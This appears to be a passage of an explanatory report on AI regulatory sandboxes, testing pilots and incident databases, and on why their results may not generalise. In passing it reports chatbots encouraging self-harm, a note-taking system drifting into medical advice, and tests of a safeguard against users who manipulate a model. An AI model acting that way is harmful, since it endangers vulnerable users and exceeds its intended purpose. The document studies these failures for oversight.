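The Chinese results combine the effects of unusual places and unusual effort, but an experiment in Kenya separated the two. Bold and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, randomly chose which schools received an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. A charity ran the scheme in some schools and the government ran it in others. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and not at all in the government's.

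Who managed the scheme in each school was decided at random, so differences between the schools are unlikely to explain the gap. The teachers' backgrounds explained little of it either. Bold and colleagues point to delays and political opposition on the government side, and to teachers interpreting the same contract differently depending on who issued it. A trial run by the charity alone would have correctly measured what the charity could achieve, but only the government could hire teachers for the whole country.

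The same problem seems to be common in education. According to a summary on the development-economics site VoxDev, measures of how well organisers carried out a set of education programmes explain much of the difference in results between studies.

Smaller classes raised test scores in the Tennessee trial mentioned earlier, and in 1996 California began paying schools to cut class sizes. The trial had needed relatively few extra teachers, but California's schools all started recruiting at once, and many of the people they hired had no experience and no full teaching certificate. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, found that smaller classes still raised achievement in California, but that the influx of such teachers offset some of the benefit.

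Even a perfectly representative sample of Californian schools might not have revealed the shortage of good teachers. If 50 schools had cut their class sizes, each could have found good teachers, and the shortage would have appeared only when thousands of schools did the same. To find such effects in advance, a government would have to run the trial across entire local job markets, or compare the number of qualified people available with the number it needs.

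### Nudges and missing results

A *nudge* is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared 26 nudge trials from academic journals with 126 run by two teams that advise American federal and local governments. The academic nudges raised the share of people doing what the organisation wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the government ones by 1.4.

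The average effect of nudges was five-sixths smaller in trials run by government teams than in trials published in journals. The journals had published only some trials, while the government teams shared all of theirs, including many unpublished ones. In the final 2022 version of their study, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap, or roughly five percentage points, to selective publication made worse by small samples. Differences between the nudges themselves account for most of the rest.

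A short calculation shows why small samples make selective publication worse. The typical academic nudge had 484 people in the group that received it. By DellaVigna and Linos's calculation, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points. This figure is always about 2.8 times the standard error, so the standard error was about 2.25 points. A result counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero:

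1.96 × 2.25 = 4.4 points

If the true effect is 1.4 points, a trial of this size can show a significant benefit only by overestimating the effect at least threefold. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate of the benefit will be far too high, even if each researcher ran an honest trial. The typical government trial had about 10,000 people in each treated group. The same calculation puts its threshold for significance at about 0.6 points, so it could detect a true effect of 1.4 points without exaggerating it.

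The journals seemed to favour significant results. More than four times as many academic trials fell just above the threshold for significance as just below it, whereas the government trials showed no such jump. In the 2020 draft, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials without a significant result had about a 10% chance of being written up and published.

The nudges also differed. Academic researchers more often spoke to people face to face or redesigned the choice, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails, and reported that institutional limits kept them further from the design they wanted. The research blog Data Colada objects to the figure of 8.7 points because it averages results that are not comparable. This is a good reason not to treat it as the effect of "a nudge", and it makes the gap with the government trials harder to interpret.

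DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to guess the average effect in the government trials. The median guess was 4 points, almost three times the actual effect. People who worked with nudges professionally came much closer, with a median guess of 1.95 points, perhaps because they had also seen the trials that failed. People who learn about AI oversight mainly from published success stories may likewise expect too much.

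### When early sites were a fair guide

Early sites that look unusual don't always have unusual results. Allcott compared 35 microcredit lenders, which make small loans to poor people, with 1,868 others. The 35 had worked with researchers on randomised trials. They were older and larger than the others, had fewer staff per borrower and differed significantly on six of eight measured traits.

Yet Gechter and Meager found little sign that trials of microcredit and cash transfers had taken place where the effects were unusual. When J-PAL, a research network that helps run trials in poorer countries, arrives in a country, trials there become cheaper, so some studies use random assignment instead of a weaker method. According to Bernard and colleagues, Gechter and Meager used these extra trials to estimate the weaker method's average error. They then subtracted that error from the results of other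 studies that had used the method, and compared the corrected results with those of the trials. The remaining difference was very small but imprecisely estimated, so they could have missed a moderate bias.

One possible explanation comes from the earlier bias formula, in which the bias shrinks as effects differ less between sites. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, analysed seven microcredit trials together and found that the true effects varied only moderately from place to place. Chance accounted for about 60% of the apparent variation. The loans were unlikely to transform household businesses or spending and may have had a negligible effect on them, so there was no large early success that could fade with expansion.

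American states also contrast with China. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) studied 602 state policies since the 1950s and found no evidence that larger or richer states were more likely to introduce new ones. The only demographic trait that predicted early adoption was a larger urban population share. In an earlier version, they described larger and richer states as "only slightly more likely" to innovate. California introduced the most policies, but Texas and Florida ranked in the middle, and Connecticut, a small state, ranked near the top.

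This makes it less likely that wealth distorts the results from pioneering states, but it doesn't show that the policies worked equally well elsewhere. DellaVigna and Kim lacked data on how well most of them worked. They also found that since 2000, a state governed by one party has been most likely to copy states governed by the same party. If a policy spreads mainly among states governed by the same party, its record may be little help in predicting what it would do in the others.

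Some measures have also remained useful at scale. Opower's letters reduced electricity use in all 111 trials, by between 0.5% and 2.6%, and the later sites still saved about three-quarters as much as the first ten. A government extrapolating from the first ten sites would have been right to expect a saving but would have overestimated its size.

The Indian charity Pratham had to redesign its programme before it worked in government schools. Pratham groups children by what they can do instead of by age, and early trials with its own volunteers and assistants improved their basic skills. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) reports that when government teachers took over, those in some states attended the training but mostly did not use the method during the school year. Schools in the state of Haryana then set aside a fixed hour for it each day, and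 officials learned the method so that they could support the teachers. Hindi scores rose by about 0.15 standard deviations. Pratham had used the failures to learn what teachers needed, and tested the new version under the conditions in which the state would have to run it.

### Which causes would affect an AI rule?

Chance findings would be a serious problem for AI oversight because pilots tend to be small. Suppose regulators test 100 measures, only 10 of which work. If each pilot has an 80% chance of detecting a measure that works and a 5% chance of approving a useless one, the regulators will see about eight real successes and four or five false ones. If the pilots are so small that they detect a working measure only 30% of the time, the regulators will see about three real successes and still four or five false ones, so most of the measures that appear to work will be useless. A second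 pilot of each apparently successful measure would remove nearly all the false successes, but only if the regulators also published the failures.

Unusual participants could bias a pilot's results in either direction. Firms with compliance staff gained more from the outside test in the earlier example, but careful firms could also gain less if they have already fixed the obvious faults. Allcott notes that such diminishing returns can make a programme less effective at the organisations keenest to try it. A regulator therefore can't correct for volunteers just by assuming the true effect is smaller. The problem largely disappears if all the firms use identical copies of one system, although they might still use the results differently.

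Extra effort is easier to predict, because a regulator can count its own staff. In the earlier example, the regulator tested six of 400 chatbots. Suppose four employees each spent ten working days on each company. Giving all 400 companies the same attention would take 16,000 working days, or about 73 full-time employees for a year. The original four could spend a combined total of only about two working days on each company. If the pilot succeeded because experts met with each company's engineers, a rule requiring companies to check their own chatbots is a different measure and needs its own trial.

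Effects on the wider market depend on what the rule requires. A software filter is easy to copy, so 400 companies could install it without causing a shortage like California's. A rule that requires specialist testers or experienced human reviewers could easily cause one, because firms would compete for the same few people and some would hire whoever was left. Scale can also help. If 300 of the companies use a model from the same supplier, one company's fault report could lead the supplier to fix the model for all of them. A pilot that compared tested and untested companies would miss this benefit, because the untested companies would receive the improved model too.

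## What do AI sandboxes and voluntary testing pilots show about firms that stayed out?

To try out ideas about AI on real firms, regulators often set up a regulatory sandbox or a testing pilot. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox to applications in 2016, and many other countries copied it. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) cites a count of about 100 such schemes worldwide by 2023. Some relax rules for the firms inside, while others only give advice. No firm has to join, but a regulator may use what it learns to write guidance for all firms.

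### From the call for applications to the final report

Few firms were left by the end of the AI Airlock pilot, a British sandbox for AI medical devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, ran the pilot in 2024 and 2025. It advertised through an open call, its existing contacts, trade associations and LinkedIn, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* page. Firms that never heard about the pilot were the first to be left out.

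MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) reports that about 40 applications arrived in the two weeks they were open, more than three-quarters of them from firms with 50 or fewer employees. MHRA suggests that large companies and universities may not have had time to get internal approval.

Nine applicants made the shortlist. Their products had to be innovative, have the potential to benefit patients, raise a regulatory problem and be ready for a trial. Most kinds of testing also required the firm to have its own data and test environment, and the MHRA expected candidates to pay for the work. Five firms joined after interviews. One then became insolvent, so the final report covers four products.

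MHRA narrowed the range of questions the pilot covered as well as the pool of firms. Applicants most often mentioned the problem of whether their product legally counted as a medical device. Three of the four remaining firms wanted to explore it, but MHRA left it out of the pilot because time was short and other bodies were already looking into it.

Small advantages at each step multiply. Suppose firms with compliance staff are 1.5 times as likely as other firms to hear about a sandbox, to apply if they hear about it, to get in if they apply, and to finish if they get in. They are then about five times as likely to appear in the final report (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), even though no single step looks very selective.

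A regulator has the application forms of the firms it rejected, so it can check whether the firms it admitted are larger or further along with their products. But it has no forms from firms that didn't apply, and those are usually the great majority of the target population.

An even smaller share of applicants can reach testing when several regulators have to agree. In 2020, the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country it chose. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not run a second round.

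### Who has no reason to apply?

Allen argues that what regulators learn from sandboxes is "skewed from the start". A firm that designed its product to comply with existing law doesn't need a sandbox, and a firm that claims the law doesn't apply to it won't ask for one. Allen says regulators therefore learn nothing from sandboxes about either kind of firm. Regulators then reject some of the firms that do apply, often without clear published criteria.

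The first half of this argument is strongest for sandboxes that offer relief from rules. Firms that already comply may still join a scheme that offers advice, publicity or technical help. The AI Airlock's candidates, for example, told evaluators that they wanted to learn about regulation, improve their safety testing and gain legitimacy. Such firms can teach a regulator something about compliance, but they are probably more eager to comply than most firms.

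MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) includes Numan, whose AI system supports people trying to lose weight. Numan and MHRA explored when such a product stops being a wellness service and becomes a medical device. Experts at a workshop concluded that several features can together make a product a medical device, even if each seems harmless alone. A firm that is unsure whether the law covers it may therefore apply, while one that is certain it isn't covered, or hopes nobody will ask, has good reason to stay away.

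Regulators may also become less critical of the firms they admit. Allen warns that a regulator can turn into a "cheerleader" for its own sandbox firms and avoid sharing bad news about them with other regulators. She cites research by law professor Doug Sarro, who found that regulators running Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms mostly acted on risks that resembled familiar ones from ordinary finance or had already caused public harm. If that is typical, a sandbox may miss new kinds of risk even in the firms inside it.

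A sandbox can also fail to show what helped its own participants, because a firm may receive advice, relief from a rule and frequent meetings with experts all at once. Sandboxes usually have no comparison group either. In the AI Airlock pilot, each firm had a dedicated case manager and met the team at least weekly. Other firms won't get that much attention, just as most Chinese regions never got the extra spending that went with policy trials.

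Older legal experiments had the same weaknesses. In 2012, the Netherlands let dentists set their own prices as an "experiment", but it made the change nationwide, which left no comparison group, and ended it early under political pressure. France's Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed two decades of French legal experiments in 2019. It found that samples were poorly constructed and that the authorities had extended some measures before evaluating them. Poor design is also a legal problem, because the main justification for treating some firms differently from their competitors is that everyone will learn from the experiment.

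### Eleven medical products

The AI Airlock has now completed two rounds. In the second, MHRA received 51 applications and admitted seven products, chosen to fit three regulatory problems. Three went through several kinds of testing, while experts discussed the other four only in workshops. Small firms again submitted most of the applications (76%). About 68% of the products submitted were working prototypes or had not yet reached clinical testing, and only 14% were already on the market.

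Many of the lessons are about gaps in the law. The pilot found, for instance, that UK rules don't specify whether or how a manufacturer may use artificially generated patient data as evidence that its device complies. One product is enough to expose such a gap, no matter how the MHRA found the product.

Other lessons are about effects, and these depend much more on the choice of product. The company AutoMedica tested a chatbot that answers doctors' questions using *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means it first looks up trusted documents and bases its answer on them. The chatbot answered 436 medical questions without inventing anything, while a baseline model produced 23 invented answers. MHRA's pilot report recommends that guidance encourage this technique.

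If we treat the 436 questions as a random sample, AutoMedica's chatbot could still invent answers to up to about 0.7% of similar questions. That is a good result for one product, but it doesn't show how well the technique would work with a worse search tool or less reliable documents.

OncoFlow, a product in the same pilot that helps doctors plan cancer treatment, also looked up clinical guidelines. It could miss important recommendations when the guidelines were poorly structured, and it risked making confident but unsupported suggestions when the search failed. Well-organised documents therefore seem to be a support factor. Guidance that recommended the technique without mentioning how the documents are organised would repeat the mistake of the Bangladeshi nutrition programme.

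MHRA says its team did not see the data that firms used for their tests or review their technical files, some of which did not exist yet. A third product, a monitoring system, detected signs at one of two hospitals that staff relied too heavily on an AI tool. MHRA warns that the results, based on 180 reports, may not hold at other hospitals. They still show that over-reliance can happen and that monitoring can detect it.

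In the second round, TORTUS, an AI system that writes up notes from medical consultations, was tested with a safeguard against users who try to manipulate it. The safeguard clearly helped in virtual tests but made no significant difference in the real-world test, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the system. A manufacturer that tested only with hostile prompts would have overestimated how much the safeguard helps in everyday use. The same could easily be true of other products, since the result depends on how ordinary users behave rather than on anything peculiar to TORTUS.

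According to the same report, about 39% of TORTUS's real-world notes went beyond the product's intended purpose without active safeguards, and about 20% did with them. These rates show that a note-taking system can give something like medical advice, but because they come from a single product, a regulator couldn't use them to estimate how many note-taking systems on sale do so.

Outside evaluators studied both rounds, but mainly asked how well the programme had worked for the people involved. For the pilot, the University of Nottingham interviewed 25 people, including candidates, MHRA staff and outside experts who had advised on the scheme. Interviewees saw the application process as fair, though rejected applicants might have disagreed. Evaluators of the second round found that participants were very satisfied and mostly wanted it to produce clearer guidance. Neither evaluation shows whether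 the lessons apply to other manufacturers.

MHRA has since expanded the programme. According to its *AI Airlock* page, a third phase began in October 2026 with several years of funding, and a separate Airlock for mental health opened to applications on 23 November. The third phase also accepts academics and others who want to propose solutions. This could bring in people with less at stake than manufacturers, but they will still be volunteers.

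### Seventeen applications in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot took products at a later stage. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by Singapore's digital regulator, launched it in February 2025 and paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI. The rules excluded proofs of concept and required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 16 of the 17 applications were already live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group.

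The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* says the aim was to turn these examples into "generalisable insights" about what to test and how. The foundation drew four recommendations from them: choose tests that suit the context, expect to have to create test data, check intermediate steps as well as final answers, and use AI models to grade answers only with care and human calibration.

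All four lessons are about how to test, so they don't require a representative sample. One of them, that no organisation had suitable test data ready to use, may even be stronger because the participants were volunteers. They were interested enough in testing to join a pilot, and organisations that had never thought about testing are unlikely to be better prepared. This is the reasoning behind a least-likely case, and it would fail only if the volunteers had unusually complicated applications.

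Only two of the pilot's 17 applications had two testing firms, and the pilot was not designed to compare testers on the same task. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same result for the same system. The pilot had therefore produced reasonable advice but not yet a reliable method.

The pilot shows even less about how safe other applications are. Even if a random sample of 17 had no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 16%, and firms volunteered these 17. Twelve had a human in the loop, meaning that a person checked or approved the AI's output as part of the normal process. In the other five, people were still heavily involved outside that process. The pilot therefore had no overlap with applications that run with little human involvement, and reweighting the 17 cannot correct for that.

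A test result can also go out of date because of the people who oversee the system. Experts at the AI Airlock's workshops suggested that people check an AI system's output less carefully once they have learned to trust it. If so, an application that was safe during a pilot partly because staff were watching closely could become less safe even if the software didn't change.

Singapore followed the pilot with a permanent sandbox. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results stay with the firm and its tester, and regulators don't see them unless the parties agree. Participants publish a limited account of their methods, without the results. Keeping results private probably makes firms more willing to join, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating a failure rate, even for the firms that took part.

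The AI Verify Foundation (2026) announced in May 2026 that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors. At least three of the 13 organisations in the latest group, including Changi General Hospital, had already taken part in the pilot with a different application or tester. The 30 applications therefore came from fewer than 30 organisations, and their results may be more alike than results from unrelated firms would be.

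### New firms and large banks

The FCA's schemes attract very different firms. The FCA (2026) reports that about 70% of applications to its sandbox come from firms no more than two years old. Of the recent applications to the sandbox and a related advice service, 37% involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. 92% of the firms were using these services for the first time.

The FCA started AI Live Testing in 2025 for firms that are ready to use AI in live markets. It is voluntary, and applicants must have a proof of concept and pass a competitive selection, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Second Cohort Of AI Live Testing Applications Now Open*. The first group of seven included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) then chose a second group of eight, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-reference company Experian. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, was in both groups.

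Lessons from the sandbox would come mostly from new firms, and those from AI Live Testing largely from established firms with compliance departments. Medium-sized firms that buy an AI tool from a supplier and don't see themselves as innovators could be rare in both. Combining the two schemes would cover a wider range of firms, but not a random sample of the market.

| Scheme | Applied | Took part | What firms needed | Main lessons | Kind of lesson |
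|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock pilot | About 40 | 5, of which 4 finished | An innovative product ready for testing | Guidance has gaps; looking up documents reduces invented answers | What can happen; effect |
| AI Airlock, second round | 51 | 7 | A product that fits one of three regulatory problems | Products can drift from their purpose; virtual tests can mislead | What can happen; how to test |
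| Singapore pilot | Not stated | 17 | Generative AI in use or close to it, and an outside tester | Fit tests to the context; calibrate AI graders | How to test |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Not stated | 7, then 8 | AI ready for live markets | Evaluation due in early 2027 | None yet |

The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027, according to its *FS25/5* (2025). The regulator also promised a report on good and poor AI practice for the whole financial sector before the end of 2026. If that report draws on AI Live Testing, firms will receive lessons from the tests before the FCA publishes its evaluation of them.

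### Money, survival and patents

The best-known independent study of a sandbox, by Cornelli and fellow economists at the Bank for International Settlements, examined whether participants in the FCA's sandbox raised more money, survived longer and obtained more patents. According to Allen, they concluded that the sandbox helped young firms raise capital and innovate. They also cautioned that this doesn't prove the sandbox benefits society overall, since running one costs public money and regulators have other aims, such as protecting consumers.

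None of these three outcomes measures compliance. An investor may back a firm because its product is safe, or because the product is profitable and nobody has noticed that it misleads customers. A firm can also survive for years while breaking a rule that the regulator rarely enforces. To measure compliance, researchers would have to inspect firms inside and outside the sandbox in the same way.

Even the finding that sandbox firms raised more money could mislead a government that wanted to admit many more firms. Cornelli and colleagues could not rule out that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. Suppose a sandbox firm raises £3 million instead of £2 million, but the extra million comes from investors who would otherwise have backed a similar firm outside the sandbox, which now raises only £1 million. A comparison would show a gap of £2 million between the two firms, although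 total investment hasn't changed. If every firm were admitted, admission would no longer help any of them stand out to investors.

The FCA's preliminary research found that about 71% of past sandbox firms were still active in September 2026. Without a figure for similar firms that stayed out, this doesn't show that the sandbox helped firms survive. The FCA is still checking whether the products the firms tested are in operation.

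### Should sandboxes favour the newest systems?

Many sandboxes look for unusual products. The MHRA announced that it would choose innovative ones to learn as much as possible from its pilot. Singapore's sandbox requires each application to add to what its organisers already know, for example by involving AI agents that act on their own or an industry that Singapore's pilot didn't cover.

Hand-picking products makes sense if the aim is to find legal problems. Suppose 50 of 1,000 products raise a legal question that existing guidance doesn't cover. A random sample of seven products would have a 70% chance of missing all 50. A regulator that read the applications and picked the seven most unusual products would probably find several of them.

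But the seven most unusual products would be a poor guide to the 950 ordinary ones. New products may fail more often because their makers have less experience with them, or less often because experts are watching. A regulator that saw many failures among AI agents might impose strict tests on simple chatbots that don't need them. It could also overlook a common fault in old, conventional software.

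A strict novelty rule also makes it harder to repeat a test to check whether its result was due to chance. If one firm finds that a safeguard works, a second firm with a similar product and the same safeguard may be rejected because it adds nothing new. Singapore's organisers seem to apply the rule flexibly, since their latest group included several customer-service and staff chatbots similar to those in the pilot.

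### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will create many more sandbox cases. The Act, passed in 2024, requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or share one with other countries, originally by 2 August 2026. Article 58 opens the sandboxes to any provider that meets transparent and fair selection criteria, and the Act gives small firms priority. These rules protect applicants from favouritism, but they don't make the admitted firms typical, because giving small firms priority will produce a sample with too many of them.

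Timing could narrow the sample further. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so firms that join a sandbox before then will be preparing early. They are likely to be more careful than firms that wait until the last moment.

When a firm leaves a sandbox, Article 57 requires the authority to write an exit report on what the firm did and the results. The firm can use the report as evidence that it complies with the Act. The report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree, and a firm with embarrassing results has little reason to agree. Anyone who reads only the published reports could therefore think too well even of the sandbox firms, much as readers of academic journals did of nudges.

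### Clarifying the law

Defenders of sandboxes can reply that most of these objections miss the point, because a sandbox is meant to clarify the law, not to estimate how many systems fail. MHRA similarly argues in its pilot report that leaving the firms' data unchecked was acceptable, because the aim was to find regulatory problems, not to decide whether a product complied.

Even a few real products can reveal problems that lawyers wouldn't have thought of, which is a good answer to criticism that the AI Airlock has only 11.

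Live testing may not be the best way to find such problems. Allen quotes a 2019 report for the United Nations that found regulators could settle most of the questions sandbox tests raise without a live test, often more cheaply through an office that advises firms. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. An advice office could hear from more firms for the same money, but it too would hear only from those that asked for advice.

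The reply also works better for finding a legal problem than for solving it. MHRA wants to write guidance on plans that let manufacturers make certain updates to an AI device without a new approval each time. Its seven products were enough to show that manufacturers don't know which updates such a plan could cover. Which updates MHRA should allow depends partly on how often each kind causes harm, including at manufacturers that test badly. If MHRA decided this from the results of careful volunteers, it might allow updates that are dangerous when less careful manufacturers make them.

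## What do incident records and audits say about systems that were never reported or inspected?

An AI incident database is a public list of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or came close to it. These databases collect systems that have already gone wrong, unlike sandboxes, which mostly attract firms that expect to do well. Volunteers send news articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors check them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find such events in the news. In 2026, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218, along with 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

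Most harms never reach these lists, so a regulator who wants to draw lessons for other systems needs to know which ones do.

### Six filters

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters:

- Detection: the harm happens and somebody can notice it.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
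- Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

In a hypothetical year, chatbots insult 10,000 users and banks' AI systems wrongly refuse 10,000 loans. An insulted user notices the insult, knows that a chatbot wrote it and can post a screenshot. A rejected applicant can't easily see how the bank treated other people and may not know that software made the decision. The bank has records but little reason to publish them.

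| Filter | Insults that pass | Insults left | Refusals that pass | Refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 9,000 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Attribution | 100% | 9,000 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Recording | 80% | 7,200 | 80% | 1,200 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 3,600 | 10% | 120 |
| Capture | 50% | 1,800 | 25% | 30 |
| Scope | 90% | 1,620 | 90% | 27 |

The database contains 60 insults for every wrongful refusal, although the two harms are equally common, because the differences at each filter multiply (3 × 2 × 1 × 5 × 2 × 1 = 60), as they did for entry into a sandbox. If the number of wrongful refusals doubled, the database would contain 54 of them, and insults would still look 30 times as common.

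The chance of passing all six filters is an inclusion probability for an event rather than a system. It is 16.2% for the insults and 0.27% for the refusals. Dividing each recorded count by its probability would recover the true 10,000 in both cases. But nobody knows the real pass rates, because estimating them would require a count of the harms that dropped out.

### Who gets into the news

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 AIID incidents and the 4,743 reports attached to them. The reports came almost exclusively from English-language media. Large technology companies developed or deployed the AI system in 35% of the incidents. This could be because their products have more users, because journalists watch these companies more closely, or because their products fail more often. These explanations can't be separated using the database.

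A few people also strongly influence what the AIID contains. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most contributors happened to read an article about an incident and sent it in. Seven of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied involved ShotSpotter, a product that helps police locate gunfire from sound recordings. They suspect this partly reflects the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. One prolific submitter told them about ending searches for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

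Harms that develop slowly are especially likely to be missing from incident records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a child's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. None of the 1,331 records contains a child's own account.

Even for harms that reach a database, the number of entries does not measure the number of people harmed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as one for each family.

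Databases can also count the same event several times. The OECD's incident monitor may treat two articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

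### Checking incidents against company filings

Companies' reports to investors could fill some of these gaps if they covered different harms. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must regularly disclose their material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the companies' filings from before and after each incident. They sorted harms into 24 types and checked whether each company had mentioned the relevant type at all.

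For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of "system failures", in which an AI system makes errors or someone attacks it, but only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

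Allmendinger and colleagues argue that a harm tends to appear in the filings once it could cost the company money. Harms that affect the public as a whole rarely give any one person grounds to sue. The databases already contain too few harms of this kind, and filings therefore do little to correct the shortage.

The comparison is lenient, because a general warning that AI can produce inaccurate results counts as covering every incident of that type. It also includes only a narrow group of companies, five of which (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. OpenAI is missing because it wasn't registered with the SEC, although the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Every incident had already passed the six filters, so the study can't show how often companies warn investors about harms that never reach the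 news.

The share of incidents that filings left out fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as many companies simply began to mention AI. The share of S&P 500 companies that named it as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to add a warning that referred to the technology, product or harm involved, so the drop in omissions doesn't show that companies learned from their incidents.

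Reporting laws may not give the public much more information. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU and California require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither requires those reports to be made public.

### What can incident records still answer?

A single well-documented case, such as the refund transcript at the start or one of the 2026 incidents involving AI agents, can show what can go wrong. Once an editor has removed the duplicates, the records also give a minimum number of incidents. For most harms, though, the true number could be far higher, as with the upper bounds given earlier for unseen systems.

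The records are also useful for studying how organisations respond to incidents. In 2023, AIID editors began tagging reports in which a company formally responded to an incident. Richards and colleagues read all 163 tagged reports and found that 97% described other kinds of response instead, such as a quote requested by a journalist or the reactions of victims and legislators. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. For example, after fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey school, the reports were detailed enough to show what parents, the school, the police and legislators did next.

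Comparing reported incidents can suggest what prompts a response, but it leaves out responses that nobody reported. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies organisations' responses using 9,705 news articles and states that its categories cover only incidents visible in the media. A company that quietly compensated a customer and fixed the fault would not appear in this data.

The records can't show how often AI systems cause harm or whether they are getting safer. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

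recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The number of recorded incidents can rise while the rate of failure falls. In the AI Incident Database, entries about chatbots and self-harm in the United States rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used other data to estimate how many times Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how many of those conversations included a bad response. The conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, while the bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, even though more people were harmed overall.

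But this estimate also relies on a hand-picked case, because Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that OpenAI's published figures held for other companies' chatbots, and OpenAI's share of users was falling. When they allowed for rough errors in their figures, they estimated a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, and a 10% chance that harm per use had risen.

The share of harms recorded can also vary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that journalists may cover a smaller share of AI failures as AI becomes routine, so recorded incidents could fall even as harm increases. It adds that companies that invest more in detecting misuse report more of it, so a careful company can look worse than a careless one.

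### Faults that nobody looked for

Inspections and audits have this problem too. An inspector doesn't have to wait for a journalist, but inspectors learn about faults only in the systems they choose to examine. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns an outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail. A court may want to predict which defendants would fail to return for trial, but it can find this out only for defendants whom a judge released. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe.

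Suppose a regulator supervises 500 banks and 500 recruitment agencies that use AI, and one in five systems in each group has a serious fault. Inspectors have visited 100 banks and five agencies, and found 20 faulty systems at the banks and one at an agency. A developer then trains a risk score on these results, treating every system without a known fault as sound. The score gives banks a risk of 4% (20 of 500) and agencies 0.2% (1 of 500), so the regulator sends nearly all its inspectors to banks again. They find more faults there, which seems to confirm the score, while 99 faulty systems at the agencies remain undiscovered.

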